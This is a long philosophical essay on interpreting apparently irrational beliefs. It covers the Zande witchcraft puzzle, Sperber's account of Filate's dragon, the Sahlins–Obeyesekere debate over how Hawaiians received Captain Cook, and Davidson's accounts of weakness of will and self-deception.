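The philosopher David Henderson divides translation into two stages. The anthropologist first relies on charity to produce a rough translation of everyday speech. She then refines it by looking for beliefs she can explain, whether or not they are true or consistent. This second stage resembles the principle of humanity, and it lets her attribute contradictory beliefs to the Azande if she can explain how they came to hold them and why the contradiction doesn't trouble them.

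### Horton's comparison with science

The anthropologist Robin Horton argued in 1967 that African religious beliefs resemble scientific theories because both explain a wide variety of visible events by a few kinds of hidden things, such as spirits or atoms. Horton also thought that some of the causal connections in these religious explanations were real. A healer who blames a spirit for an illness usually goes on to identify the quarrel that provoked the spirit, and quarrels may well make people ill.

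Horton thought the main difference was that people in what he called closed cultures were not aware of alternatives to their theories. He later distinguished "primary theory", about medium-sized solid objects, from "secondary theory", about hidden things. Primary theory is much the same everywhere and provides the bridgehead, while secondary theory varies between cultures.

This account explains why people might keep a theory despite some failures, as scientists also do. French mentions the physicist Niels Bohr, whose early model of the atom was inconsistent. But Bohr knew this and was looking for a consistent theory to replace it, while Evans-Pritchard says the Azande had no theoretical interest in the inheritance puzzle. Horton's comparison therefore works better for how the Azande explain misfortunes than for how they responded to the puzzle.

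### Three explanations of the undrawn conclusion

#### A missing premise

The Azande may hold some further belief that blocks the argument. The philosopher Merrilee Salmon points out that some of them told Evans-Pritchard that the witchcraft substance can be "cool", or inactive, so a man can have it without being a witch. Others said that only close relatives inherit it. Timm Triplett, in *Azande Logic Versus Western Logic?* (1988), concludes that their logic is "impeccably Aristotelian", since they find the conclusion unacceptable and infer that one of the premises must be false, as anyone might.

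The reply about close relatives needs more explanation, because if every father passes the substance to every son, it cannot stop at close relatives. *Zande Sorites* (2014) identifies the puzzle as a sorites argument, like the one about a heap of sand. Removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else, but if we accept this every time, a single grain must be a heap. Most people reject that conclusion without being able to say where the argument goes wrong, and we do not think them irrational for continuing to talk about heaps. The comparison is closest if the Azande think that witchcraft weakens as the relationship becomes more distant. If the substance is either present or absent, nothing in the argument is vague in the way that "heap" is.

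#### A different logic

David Cooper proposed that the Azande reason about witchcraft with a three-valued logic, in which a statement can be true, false or indeterminate. If the premise about inheritance is indeterminate, they can reject the conclusion without contradicting themselves. Cooper's evidence was that they could not test the premise and did not care about the inconsistency.

Salmon objected that the Azande's indifference does not show that anything is indeterminate. In Cooper's logic, the value of "not p" is 1 minus the value of "p", and a conjunction has the lower of the values of its two parts. So "All Azande are witches and not all Azande are witches" can have the value ½ only if both parts do. But the Azande think it is true that not all of them are witches, because some post-mortems find no witchcraft substance. The contradiction is therefore simply false. Salmon also found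 no evidence that they considered the inheritance of witchcraft untestable in principle. Nor does Cooper need a new logic to make his point, since someone who uses ordinary logic can also decline to draw a conclusion when unsure of a premise.

Jennings (1989), in *Zande Logic and Western Logic*, describes logic as the patterns of thought that a society selects from those its members are naturally inclined to. In his view, the contradiction appears only when outsiders apply Western logic to Zande beliefs. He dismisses the replies that Salmon and Triplett rely on as the reactions of individuals, which are not evidence of established Zande thought. French finds it implausible that people would follow one logic individually and another as a society, and it is hard to see what evidence could show that they do.

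#### Lack of interest

The Azande may have had no reason to work out who in a clan is a witch. Evans-Pritchard (1935), in *Witchcraft*, reports that they ask the oracle only whether a man's witchcraft is making a particular person ill at the time, never whether he is a witch. They put forward the names of people they are on bad terms with. If the oracle names a man, he says he is sorry and had no idea, and blows out water as a sign of goodwill. A distant clansman who bears no one ill will does not concern them, even if he has witchcraft in his belly.

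*The theory of dyadic morality explains the logic of Zande witchcraft* (Research in Estonia, 2020) offers a psychological explanation along similar lines. In this theory, people understand a wrong as one agent harming one victim. A sick man wants to know who is harming him, and the idea that a whole clan are witches does not help him find out.

This indifference is not peculiar to the Azande. Wolfram quotes the anthropologist Bronisław Malinowski, who wrote in 1916 that contradictory beliefs can exist side by side and that people may ignore "a perfectly obvious inference". He said this was true of beliefs "whether savage or civilised".

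### What evidence would decide between them

An anthropologist could distinguish the three explanations by asking about inheritance before presenting the puzzle, trying the same form of inference on another topic, and seeing how people respond when something important depends on the answer.

| | Missing premise | Different logic | Lack of interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| How far do people say witchcraft is inherited, before hearing the puzzle? | They agree on a limit | They give no limit | They have no settled view |
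| Do they make similar inferences on other subjects? | Yes | No, or only on some subjects | Yes |
| What do they do if the answer matters? | Apply the limit they already had | Keep the premises and still reject the conclusion | Start to argue, and revise a premise |

The evidence on the first question is poor. The remarks about cool witchcraft and close relatives seem to be replies to the puzzle, so the Azande may have thought of them on the spot. If most people had stated the same limit without being prompted, Salmon and Triplett would have a much stronger case.

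Clan membership, like witchcraft, passes from father to son, and the Azande follow that chain well enough to know who has to help avenge a death or pay compensation. They also reject contradictory verdicts from the oracle and start again, even though those verdicts are about witchcraft. Jennings explains this by saying that the trouble with hearing that it is and is not raining is that we cannot both take and leave the umbrella. But if the Azande avoid contradictions whenever they have to act, as we do, they do not seem to have a different logic.

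Zande beliefs about vengeance help with the third question. When a man dies, his family make magic to kill the witch responsible. Suppose a neighbour then dies, and the family learn from the oracle that their magic killed him. The neighbour's own family will still blame another witch and set out to avenge him. He has therefore died both as a guilty witch and as an innocent victim.

Families keep secret the names of those they have killed by magic, so most people never notice the conflict. When people do notice it, they try to resolve it. If the first family learn that the neighbour's relatives have ended their mourning, as if they had avenged him, they conclude that those relatives were only pretending, to hide that he was a witch. The princes, whose own oracles confirm the verdicts, know about every case. When Evans-Pritchard asked Prince Gangura how a death could be due both to witchcraft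 and to vengeance-magic, the prince smiled and admitted that all was not well with the system.

We would expect this if the Azande use ordinary logic but seldom have a reason to put these beliefs together. Lack of interest therefore seems the best explanation, though some people may have found a missing premise when Evans-Pritchard pressed them. The princes are a partial exception, because they saw the problem and left the system as it was. But they had a motive to do so, since they controlled the oracles and gained power from them.

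Nearly all of this evidence comes from one observer. French warns that philosophers are analysing Zande beliefs as Evans-Pritchard organised them. The anthropologist Peter Geschiere, rereading the 1937 book, contrasts its picture of an orderly system of explanation with the uncertainty and disorder that recent studies of witchcraft emphasise. Anthropologists of Evans-Pritchard's generation wanted to show, against Western prejudice, that other cultures were coherent. If he made Zande beliefs tidier than they were, he may also have made the contradiction sharper. (Some later writers treat such beliefs as only half understood by the people who hold them, which would also make the contradiction less definite.)

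### How irrational were the Azande?

Lukes distinguishes several ways a belief can be irrational. For example, it may be inconsistent or false, or people may hold it on too little evidence or refuse to let experience count against it. The inheritance puzzle is at most a case of inconsistency. It concerns a few beliefs that the Azande seldom had reason to compare, and Cherniak's minimal rationality allows for such lapses. On the evidence we have, the puzzle does not show systematic error or massive irrationality.

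The Azande's trust in the oracle is better evidence of systematic error. Many people repeatedly explained its failures, always in ways that protected it. They did so partly because each person saw only a few verdicts and grew up among people who trusted the oracle. An interpreter who imagined herself in that position could expect to trust it too. But the Azande noticed particular failures and did not consider what they implied about the oracle in general, which is a mistake in reasoning as well as a lack of information.

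Even so, this falls far short of massive irrationality. Evans-Pritchard says that most Zande talk was common sense and that witchcraft came up in only a small part of it. Once he had learned their mystical ideas, he used them easily, because one followed from another as reasonably as our common-sense ideas do. He could not have learned them if the Azande had been as indifferent to the consequences of everything else they said as they were to the puzzle about clans.

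## A request to kill a dragon and the reception of Captain Cook

Most philosophers who argued about the Azande assumed that believing in witches was the same sort of state as believing in termites. The French anthropologist Dan Sperber questioned this assumption in "Apparently Irrational Beliefs" (1982), which begins with an old man in Ethiopia who asked him to kill a dragon. Two anthropologists later disagreed about whether the Hawaiians who received the British explorer James Cook had held the strange belief attributed to them.

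### Filate's dragon

In August 1969 Sperber was doing fieldwork among the Dorze of southern Ethiopia when an old man called Filate came to him in great excitement and asked him to kill an animal that lived within two days' walk. It was golden all over, with a heart of gold and a single horn on the nape of its neck. Filate said he would come back the next day with someone who had seen it, but he didn't.

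Filate was not senile, and he was too poor to drink. Sperber considers three other explanations of beliefs like his. One is that people reason sensibly from poor evidence. This may well be why many societies have thought the earth flat, but it is hard to see what evidence could have led the Fataleka of the Solomon Islands to say that the earth is the fifth of nine layers, with flutes in the fourth, crocodiles in the seventh and nothing in the eighth.

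Another explanation is that people are speaking figuratively. Bororo men in Brazil say that they are red macaws. The anthropologist Christopher Crocker found that Bororo women keep macaws as pets and that the men, who depend on women in important ways, are being ironic about their own position. Filate's request is harder to read figuratively, because he wanted Sperber to kill something.

Relativists say that people of different cultures live in different worlds, so a heart of gold might be possible in Filate's world. Sperber answers that if cultures differed this much, a child would have to discover which world she was in before she could learn anything about it. That would require more inborn mental equipment than learning about a world whose basic categories were the same for everyone, whereas relativists usually want to assume less.

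### Half-understood beliefs

Sperber's own solution keeps the translation. Filate said there was a dragon with a heart of gold, and that is what he meant. Sperber instead asks in what way Filate believed it.

He distinguishes factual beliefs from representational beliefs. A person treats a factual belief as plain knowledge and freely draws conclusions from it. She holds a representational belief because of something else she believes about it, for example that a reliable person said it, and she can hold it without fully understanding it.

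Suppose Bob hears on the news that stagflation is now the main problem of Western economies. He isn't sure whether "stagflation" means stagnant inflation or a combination of inflation and stagnation, but he believes the journalist and infers that Western economies have a new problem. Sperber denies that Bob simply believes that one or the other is the main problem. That either-or belief would be true even if the journalist meant the combination and the main problem was really stagnant inflation. But Bob would then say he had been wrong, because he had believed whatever the journalist meant.

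The two kinds of belief have to meet different standards. A factual belief should be consistent with the person's other factual beliefs on closely related subjects. Nobody can fully check a half-understood sentence in this way, so it would be irrational to treat it as fact. It may still be rational to believe that the sentence is true, whatever it means, if it comes from a good source. Catholics who call the Trinity a mystery say that its meaning is beyond human understanding. They can have reasons to trust the Church without being able to explain how three persons are one God.

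Sperber first argued that a well-designed mind would keep half-understood sentences apart from its plain facts, so that contradictions could not enter unnoticed. In *Intuitive and Reflective Beliefs*, Sperber (1997) calls the plain facts intuitive beliefs and the sentences kept apart from them reflective beliefs. He admits that his first argument is not quite compelling, because our minds may not be well designed, and offers a new one. Lisa hears her science teacher say that there are millions of suns in the universe. She has only used "Sun" as a name for one object, so she lacks the concept she would need to store his statement as a plain fact. But she can think that there are millions of "suns", whatever he means by that, and she will repeat the statement and infer that there are many suns. Most people would say that she believes it.

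This shows that people hold some beliefs in the second way, but not that they hold every half-understood belief like this. In Cognition and Culture's *Believing Maurice Bloch on doubting, doubting him on believing*, Sperber says he has never persuaded the anthropologist Maurice Bloch of the distinction. According to Cognition and Culture's *Opacity tasting with Dan and Maurice*, Bloch thinks people can hold obscure religious beliefs intuitively, without any reasoning or trust. Sperber's argument about Lisa rules this out only if the believer can't form the thought that the sentence expresses, which may be hard to establish for a creed repeated since childhood.

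Sharp (1987), in *giant fish, giant otters, and dinosaurs*, discusses a Canadian Chipewyan community's beliefs about nonexistent creatures. He objects that Sperber's approach depends on a model of the brain as something like a computer. This objection is less of a problem for the 1997 version, which assumes only that people can think about what others say and that their own concepts are limited at any given time.

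### What Filate did about the dragon

Beliefs that people hold on trust can lead to action. Filate went to look for Sperber three times, and when Sperber said he had no gun, Filate asked whether he could get one.

Trust can explain this. If a railway employee tells you that the last Sunday train to Oxford is at 11:45, you will plan your day around it. Sperber guesses that a trader told Filate about the dragon on a market day. Filate's neighbours would have gone to look if he had reported a stray warthog, but they would have laughed at a dragon. A foreigner might believe him and even pay him. If Filate thought this way, he risked little by asking and could have gained a good deal, even if he was less sure of the dragon than he would have been of a warthog.

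This explanation relies on Filate's trust in the trader and hardly at all on his not understanding what the trader said. The dragon had a colour, a horn and a location, and anyone could have gone to look for it, so it was not obscure in the way the Trinity is. Sperber imagines that Filate could not have said how a heart of gold beats, but many people believe in electric eels without knowing how they make electricity. If Filate understood the story, he was reasoning from poor evidence, which was the first explanation Sperber considered. Sperber expects that explanation to work for inherited beliefs that people understand, so he could accept it for the dragon and keep his theory for the Trinity.

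### Can the distinction excuse any belief?

In 1982 Sperber wrote that if a belief looks irrational when we treat it as factual, that is reason enough to suppose that it is representational and half-understood. Gellner's complaint about methods that can never find an absurd belief applies to this rule. An interpreter who followed it would conclude, from the absurdity of a statement alone, that the speaker did not fully understand it.

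Sperber also mentions some independent signs. Believers may agree that a sentence is true but argue about what it means. When an anthropologist asks what follows from it, they may reply that it is the tradition or that their ancestors knew. We could add that they seldom rely on it when reasoning about other things. Belief in the Trinity shows most of these signs. The shopkeeper who says he made a profit every month and also lost money in March shows none of them. He knows what a profit is, and he isn't repeating what an authority told him. So an interpreter who looks for these signs can excuse some contradictions and not others.

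Nobody looked for them in Filate's case. Sperber admits he could have asked questions, but he was anxious not to hurt Filate's feelings or seem a coward, so he said foreigners might be good at killing dragons but were no good at tracking them. He left this part of the conversation out of his diary, and later took it as evidence that he and Filate were not so different. His reply also shows how misleading behaviour can be, since anyone who overheard it would have thought he believed in dragons.

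If Sperber is right, the coherence principle may apply mainly to factual beliefs, which he guesses people in every culture keep highly consistent. A population could then share doctrines that contradict one another and still reason well, as long as its members had good reason to trust their teachers.

### Cook at Hawaii

Lukes (2000), in *Different cultures, different rationalities?*, outlines the events. In late 1778 Cook arrived off the island of Hawaii with two large ships during the Makahiki, a festival that celebrated the yearly return of the god Lono from a distant land called Kahiki. Priests carried Lono's image clockwise around the island during the festival, and Cook's ships sailed around it in the same direction. When Cook landed, priests wrapped him in cloth, held out his arms and fed him pig. He left at the end of the festival but soon came back with a broken mast, and this time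 the people were hostile. Islanders stole one of his boats, he went ashore to take their king hostage, and a crowd killed him.

The American anthropologist Marshall Sahlins argued that the Hawaiians received Cook as a form of the god Lono. The Sri Lankan anthropologist Gananath Obeyesekere replied in *The Apotheosis of Captain Cook* (1992) that they received him as a chief.

| Event | Sahlins | Obeyesekere |
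|---|---|---|
| Priests wrap Cook in cloth and hold out his arms | They welcome him as Lono, whose image has this shape | They install him as a chief |
| Hawaiians call him Lono | He is a form of the god | It is his name as a chief |
| Hawaiians kill him | He has returned in the wrong season and threatens the king's position | Feeding his crews has used up their supplies |

Sahlins (1989), in *Captain Cook at Hawaii*, was already answering three Danish scholars who thought that Hawaiian writers at an American mission school had created the story in the 1830s. Much of his evidence is older:

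- After Cook's death, two priests secretly brought part of his body to the British. They asked when "the Erono" would return and what he would do to them. Lieutenant King recorded the question, and two other members of the expedition confirmed it.
- In 1791 Hawaiians asked the trader James Colnett whether Cook would come back, and told him that Cook had caused two volcanic eruptions. In Hawaiian myth, the Lono of the Makahiki lights the fires of the volcano goddess Pele.
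- Joshua Dimsdell, who lived on the island from 1792 to 1801, said that people sacrificed to Cook in several temples. He also said that he had seen Cook's bones.
- In 1806 William Mariner heard from a foreign resident that priests carried the bones in a procession every year. Hawaiians living in Tonga later confirmed the resident's account.

The first American missionaries arrived in 1820, so they cannot have invented all this. (The British thought they had buried nearly all of Cook's bones at sea, so the relics may not have been his.) But Obeyesekere accepts that Hawaiians made Cook a god after killing him, and all four reports date from after his death. The evidence from his lifetime is mainly the name and the ceremonies, which Obeyesekere interprets differently.

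### Practical rationality and Hawaiian gods

Obeyesekere mainly argues that all human beings share what he calls practical rationality, the ability to think through a problem and weigh the considerations on each side. Without it, he says, people could hardly run an economy or plan a war. The Hawaiians could see that Cook's men did not look Polynesian and could not speak their language, and they knew the ships came from "Britannee". They could also tell these ships from the tiny canoe they set afloat for Lono at the end of the festival. Obeyesekere therefore finds it very hard to believe that they took Cook for Lono. He thinks Europeans, who liked to imagine that natives worshipped them, read the belief into what they saw, and that missionaries later taught it to the Hawaiians.

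Sahlins replied in *How "Natives" Think* (1995) that none of these facts would have troubled Hawaiians. Their gods were normally invisible and came from beyond the horizon, and Lono himself was foreign. Cook had come in the right season and sailed in the right direction. He also looked like Lono's image when his arms were held out and cloth was around him, but this is weak evidence because the priests had arranged it. Sahlins complained that when Obeyesekere calls something hard to believe or natural to suppose, he tries to "substitute our good sense for theirs".

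Sahlins is right about this part of the argument. Someone who already thinks that gods appear in human form might take a sea captain for a god, even though a modern professor would not. Obeyesekere's doubts about the sources are more serious, because they do not depend on what he finds believable. European officers may well have mistaken words that Hawaiians would use to any great chief for worship.

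### Truth against reasoning

Obeyesekere and Sahlins each claimed to be defending the Hawaiians. Obeyesekere thought Sahlins had repeated a story that makes them look childish, and Sahlins thought Obeyesekere had left them no ideas of their own. An interpreter can't work out which beliefs to attribute to people just by wanting to respect them.

The two parts of interpretive charity, attributing true beliefs and attributing reasonable inferences, conflict here. An interpreter who cares most about truth will side with Obeyesekere, in whose account the Hawaiians correctly believed that Cook was a powerful man from abroad. One who cares most about how people reason from their own assumptions may side with Sahlins, in whose account the Hawaiians drew a reasonable but false conclusion from their beliefs about gods.

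The conflict is narrower than either of them suggests. Sahlins agrees that the Hawaiians knew Cook was an individual man. In his view they *recognised* him as one of the forms the god Lono could take, rather than *mistaking* him for Lono. So on both interpretations, the Hawaiians were right about what they could see and were not irrational.

Dresner defends a version of charity close to the principle of humanity, which asks an interpreter to imagine herself in the other person's position. This helps only if she knows what that position includes. An interpreter who imagines herself on the beach with her own ideas about gods will expect to see a foreign captain, but if she also imagines having grown up with Lono, she may expect to see Lono. So we can't use the principle to settle the dispute until historians have established what Hawaiians believed about their gods in 1778.

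### Later assessments

The Times Higher Education review of Sahlins's reply also expressed suspicion of a universal practical rationality that looked so familiar. *Aloha, aloha*, in the London Review of Books, called Obeyesekere's book a powerful attack and warned that the question only appears simple.

Lukes prefers Sahlins's method of interpreting what people do in light of their whole culture, but he rejects Sahlins's slogan "different cultures, different rationalities" for the reason he had given against Winch. Sahlins could explain Hawaiian beliefs about Cook only because the Hawaiians drew inferences and recognised people much as everyone does. This seems right, and it means Sahlins found different premises rather than a different logic. Lukes adds that people in every culture try to understand, predict and control their surroundings, and that the standards for judging their success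 don't belong to any one culture.

Obeyesekere's approach reminded Lukes of the charity that Davidson and Grandy recommend. Lukes had recommended it to anthropologists himself in 1982, but the dispute about Cook convinced him he had been wrong. The dispute is a good reason for anthropologists not to maximise agreement with the people they study, but a weaker reason to reject Grandy's principle, because Sahlins also explains the Hawaiians' belief by the position they were in.

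### Which Hawaiians?

Sahlins and Obeyesekere both accept that Hawaiians did not all think alike. In one widely told story, the man who first stabbed Cook did not believe that Cook was a god and wanted to see whether he would bleed. Sahlins remarks that people would hardly have repeated this story unless most of them had believed that Cook was Lono. That is plausible, but the surviving versions come from after Cook's death, when his cult had begun.

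Sahlins also says that the chiefs and priests controlled the land and could make people bring Cook offerings, whatever those people thought of him. By Sperber's distinction, someone who gave Cook a pig may have found it obvious that Cook was Lono, or may have accepted it because the priests said so, without much idea of what it meant. He may also not have believed it at all and brought the pig because his chief told him to.

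## A man who acts against his own judgement

A Hawaiian who gave Cook a pig only because his chief told him to was acting sensibly, whatever he thought of Cook. Someone who does what he thinks he had better not do is harder to understand. Davidson discusses such a man in "Paradoxes of Irrationality" (1982), using an example from Sigmund Freud. The man stumbles on a branch in a park and throws it into the hedge so that it won't endanger anyone else. On the way home, it occurs to him that the branch may be sticking out of the hedge. He gets off his tram, goes back and puts the branch back where he found it.

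So far the man has had a reason for everything he did except stumbling. Davidson then supposes that he weighed the danger to passers-by against the time and trouble of the trip back, decided that he would do better to stay on the tram, and went back anyway. Philosophers call this weakness of will, or *akrasia*. The man knowingly breaks a norm that he accepts, whereas many of the students who misjudged Linda did not realise they were making a mistake.

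### Why the case looks paradoxical

We normally explain an action by citing a belief and a desire that made it attractive to the person and caused him to do it. The man in the park wanted to remove a danger and believed that moving the branch would do so. This explains his return, but it also makes the return look reasonable. If we say instead that some force drove him back, as a gust of wind might, he no longer looks reasonable, but he doesn't look irrational either, because being pushed by a force is not a failure of reasoning. Davidson concludes that an explanation of irrationality can fail by turning it into "a concealed form of rationality", or by removing the background of rationality that we need to diagnose it.

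Three older views avoid the problem by attributing the man's action to ignorance, passion or forgetfulness. People do sometimes act for these reasons, but none of them fits a man who calmly gets off the tram while thinking that he should stay on it. Socrates, as Plato presents him, held that nobody willingly acts against what he knows to be best, so the man must have misjudged what was best. In Euripides' play, Medea begs her own hand not to kill her children, as if her passion were an outside force. If the man was like her, he did not go back intentionally. Aristotle suggested that a weak-willed person loses touch with part of what he knows, so the man may have forgotten how much trouble the trip would be.

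Weakness of will need not involve temptation. In "How is Weakness of the Will Possible?" (1969), Davidson imagines relaxing in bed and remembering that he hasn't brushed his teeth. His teeth are strong, and getting up may spoil his sleep, so he judges it better to stay where he is. He gets up and brushes them anyway because his sense of duty is stronger than his desire for comfort, and so he acts against his own judgement.

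### The 1969 account

Davidson starts that essay with three claims that all seem true:

1. If someone wants to do one thing more than another and believes he is free to do either, he will do the first if he intentionally does either of them.
2. If someone judges that it would be better to do one thing than another, he wants to do it more.
3. People sometimes intentionally do one thing while judging that, all things considered, another would be better.

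The first two seem to rule out the third. If the man judges it better to stay on the tram, he wants to stay more than he wants to go back, so he will not intentionally go back.

Davidson resolves the problem by comparing practical reasoning with weather forecasting. A falling barometer makes rain likely, and a red sky at night makes it unlikely. If we could draw an unconditional conclusion from either sign alone, on an evening with both we would have to conclude that it will almost certainly rain and that it almost certainly won't. We avoid the contradiction by treating each sign as evidence that supports a conclusion to some extent. Reasons for action work the same way. The danger to passers-by supports going back, and the trouble of the trip supports staying on the tram.

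Once the man has considered everything he thinks relevant, he can make two kinds of judgement:

- A conditional judgement is about what his reasons support. He judges that, given all of them, staying is better than going back. Davidson would write this as pf(*a* is better than *b*, *e*), where "pf" is short for *prima facie*, *a* is staying, *b* is going back, and *e* is everything the man takes to be relevant.
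- An unconditional judgement does not mention reasons. He judges simply that *b* is better than *a*, and he goes back.

These judgements don't contradict each other, because the first is only about what *e* supports. The first two claims concern unconditional judgements and the third concerns a conditional one, so all three can be true. A norm that Davidson calls the principle of continence links the two kinds of judgement. It requires a person to perform the action he judges best on the basis of all the available relevant reasons. The man breaks this principle, like a forecaster who agrees that his evidence as a whole points to rain and then predicts a dry day.

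The first two claims imply that anyone who acts intentionally acts on his unconditional judgement. If the man insists that he thought staying was better, full stop, and not just better in light of his reasons, Davidson would have to say that he is wrong about his own state of mind. Many people would describe their own lapses as the man does, which is a reason to doubt the second claim.

The account also doesn't explain why the lapse occurred. The man went back because of the danger, but Davidson says the man had no reason for failing to act on his better reasons.

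### The partitioned mind

In 1982 Davidson tried to show how such a lapse could come about. A simpler case is a young man who very much wishes he had a well-turned calf, and who believes that he has one because he wishes it. The belief is pleasant, so he has a reason to want to hold it, but his wish is no evidence about his leg. It causes the belief without being a reason for it. The story of the park has more steps:

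1. The man wants to put the branch back. He weighs this desire against the trouble of the trip and decides that the trouble matters more.
2. He accepts the principle of continence, which tells him to stay on the tram.
3. His desire to put the branch back makes him ignore the principle. The desire gives him a motive for ignoring it, but no reason to think it is wrong.
4. The desire has therefore influenced him twice, once as a reason that he outweighed and once as a mere cause.

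One person's mental states often cause another's without being reasons for them. Suppose a woman grows a beautiful flower because she wants her neighbour to come into her garden. He longs to look at it and comes in. Her wish caused his longing but was not his reason for it, and he may not even know about her wish. Davidson suggests that this can also happen within one mind if the mind has parts. He draws a boundary wherever one mental state causes another without being a reason for it. In the man's case, the boundary separates his judgement that he should stay on the tram from his intention to go back, each grouped with the beliefs and aims that support it.

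Davidson borrowed the idea of a divided mind from Freud but kept only its outline. The parts of the mind he describes need not be permanent or unconscious, and they are not little people inside the person. They overlap, so two parts can both include the man's beliefs about trams and hedges.

If the man's mind is divided into parts, an interpreter can find each part more consistent than the whole. She can explain both his judgement and his intention in the ordinary way, by his reasons for each, and she needs another kind of explanation only for the step between them. Partition supports charity in this respect, but Davidson admits that it also conflicts with charity, because it allows inconsistent attitudes in one mind. He answers that this is a matter of degree, since we can understand small lapses against a largely rational background, but large ones destroy it.

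A mental cause can fail to be a reason without being a sign of irrationality. Gozzano (1999), in *Davidson on Rationality and Irrationality*, reports Alfred Mele's example of someone who uses an acronym to remember the seven hills of Rome. Thinking of the acronym causes her to think of the hills but isn't a reason for doing so. Gozzano replies that Davidson says only that irrationality requires such causes, not that they always produce it. Davidson says the same about people who change a desire they disapprove of. A smoker who wants to be healthy may train himself to find cigarettes disgusting, although his health is no reason to think they taste bad. So an interpreter who finds a boundary still has to show that the person has broken one of his own norms.

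### Carlos and his driving test

In "Deception and Division" (1986), Davidson uses partition to explain self-deception. In his example, Carlos has failed his driving test twice, and his instructor doesn't sound hopeful. In his favour, Carlos knows the examiner and thinks he can be charming. He realises that the evidence as a whole suggests he will fail, but he finds the thought of failing again very painful.

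Carlos reasons sensibly about how to feel better. Believing that he will fail is painful, so he would be better off believing that he will pass. He dwells on the encouraging evidence and avoids thinking about the rest until he does believe it. But he still knows that his evidence favours failure, so he has broken the requirement of total evidence, the norm that we should believe whichever hypothesis all our available evidence best supports. Davidson calls this weakness of the warrant, which is the counterpart in belief to weakness of will.

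In the extreme case, Carlos believes that he will pass and also believes that he won't. Davidson denies that anyone could believe the plain contradiction "I will pass and I will not pass", because nothing a person said or did would be good enough evidence of that belief. But someone can believe each half without putting them together, and the boundary represents this separation. According to Davidson, the irrational step is creating the boundary, which cuts the requirement of total evidence off from the rest of Carlos's mind. Carlos's wish to avoid a painful conclusion causes that step but does not justify it.

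The British philosopher David Pears thought that a self-deceiver must forget or hide from himself how he came by his belief. Davidson objects that someone who managed this would end up with consistent beliefs and might never have been irrational. Carlos's comforting belief is less secure. The evidence keeps threatening it, so his fear of failing has to sustain it.

Davidson's idea of a partitioned mind fits Carlos, the self-deceiver, better than it fits the weak-willed man in the park. Davidson says that a self-deceiver cannot survey his whole mind without erasing the boundary between its parts. But he also says that in a standard case of weak will, the person knows what he is doing, why he is doing it, and that it is not for the best. If the man in the park can survey all of this while on the tram and still go back, it is hard to see what the boundary keeps apart.

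Davidson made a weaker claim for the idea in "Who is Fooled?" (1997), where he described the self-deceiver as having "a single mind not wholly integrated". He also doubted that any one scheme would fit every example.

### Why the man must accept the norm he breaks

Davidson illustrates his view of irrationality in "Incoherence and Irrationality" (1985) with a mistake of his own. One warm afternoon in Princeton, he walked into the house next door, thinking it was his. He was slightly startled when his neighbour's wife, who often visited his home, offered him a drink. He thought someone had rearranged the furniture, and then that much of it was new. He realised his mistake only when he saw that the room was a mirror image of his own.

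He says his belief that he was at home was not irrational by itself. But he normally considers other hypotheses when he finds himself inventing strange explanations. This time he did not, and so departed from his own standards without noticing.

If irrationality is always a conflict with one's own standards, the man in the park might escape the charge by saying that he never accepted the principle of continence. Davidson seemed to allow this in 1982, but Amen points out in *Davidson on Irrationality and Division* that Davidson had ruled it out by 1985. He then held that every creature with beliefs and intentions must mostly conform to the principle, whether or not the creature could state it. He thought this was probably why Aristotle denied that anyone could be habitually weak-willed.

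That denial is too strong if it applies to each area of a person's life. A woman may decide every January that she should do her tax return at once, and every year leave it until the last night. Her friends can understand and predict this. The denial is more plausible for a person's conduct in general. If a man's judgements about what was best *never* affected what he did, we would have little reason to think they were judgements about what to do.

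### Does a strong desire explain enough?

The American philosopher John Heil thought Davidson had made the mind needlessly complicated. Amen quotes Heil's example of someone who insults a man called Wayne against his own better judgement. On Heil's account, the person's desire to insult Wayne is stronger than the low rank he gives it when he considers what he has most reason to do would suggest. Similarly, the man in the park may want to move the branch more than he thinks the danger warrants.

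Amen replies that this describes weakness of will without addressing the puzzle. The intention to insult Wayne conflicts with the principle of continence, and citing a strong desire does not explain how one undivided mind could contain both without accepting an open contradiction. But Amen assumes that an undivided mind would have to put the two together. Heil can deny that, since haste or inattention often keeps people from combining their beliefs, and a strong desire may sometimes override a principle that a person usually follows.

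Heil's explanation therefore seems sufficient for the man in the park. It helps less with Carlos, because a strong desire to pass explains why he would practise his parking but not why he believes he will pass.

Mele's account of self-deception in *Self-Deception Unmasked* (2001) can explain Carlos's case. Mele argues that people usually deceive themselves without intending to and without also believing the truth. Someone wants a thing to be true, and this desire biases how she gathers and interprets evidence, until she has a false belief that her evidence doesn't support. Carlos might think often about the friendly examiner, decide that his instructor is hard on everyone, and come to believe that he will pass. He would not have to believe that he will fail as well.

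Carlos's behaviour could give some evidence about which account is right. If he simply believes that he will pass, he should be willing to take a realistic practice test. If he makes excuses whenever his instructor suggests one, he probably still suspects the truth. This would not prove Davidson right, because a suspicion is weaker than a belief, and Mele can allow for suspicions. Mele's account seems better for most everyday self-deception, since it explains the same behaviour with fewer beliefs. An interpreter who uses it attributes a systematic error that most people recognise in themselves, without having to partition anyone's mind.

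### Irrationality without inconsistency

Some critics think Davidson was wrong to identify irrationality with inconsistency. Davidson describes a man who finds his rake missing and concludes, on little evidence, that his neighbour stole it. Davidson does not call the man irrational if he considers his evidence sufficient and has no evidence against his suspicion. Most people would still say the man reasoned badly by jumping to a conclusion, even though none of his beliefs conflict.

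In 1997 Davidson conceded that his usage might require "a degree of verbal legislation". That usage matters because the thesis that believers cannot be massively irrational is easier to defend if fewer faults count as irrational. Someone who formed most of his beliefs as carelessly as the one about the rake might be quite consistent, but we would still hesitate to call him largely rational.

### Must each part be rational?

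Gozzano argues that partitioning the mind is incompatible with Davidson's holism, the view that a belief has its content only because of its connections with many others. In his version of the story, Carlos has a lottery ticket and believes both that he will probably win and that he probably won't. If these beliefs are in separate parts of his mind, each part seems to need its own network of beliefs about lotteries and its own copy of the norms of reasoning.

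Davidson can answer the first half of this objection by saying that the parts overlap. Carlos's beliefs about his chances contradict each other only if they are about the same lottery, so they must share most of their background. The norms are more of a problem, because Davidson says the boundary cuts off the requirement of total evidence. If the hopeful part of Carlos's mind lacks that requirement, it is hard to see how it could be more rational than Carlos as a whole. It would be better to say that the boundary cuts off the discouraging evidence. The hopeful part could then reason well from the evidence that remains.

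Gozzano treats the mind as undivided and places the division between a person's actual mind and the more rational mind that an interpreter expects him to have. On this view, irrationality is always a judgement made by someone else, so a person alone on an island could not be irrational. This is hard to accept, because the man on the tram needs no observer to know that he is acting against his own judgement.

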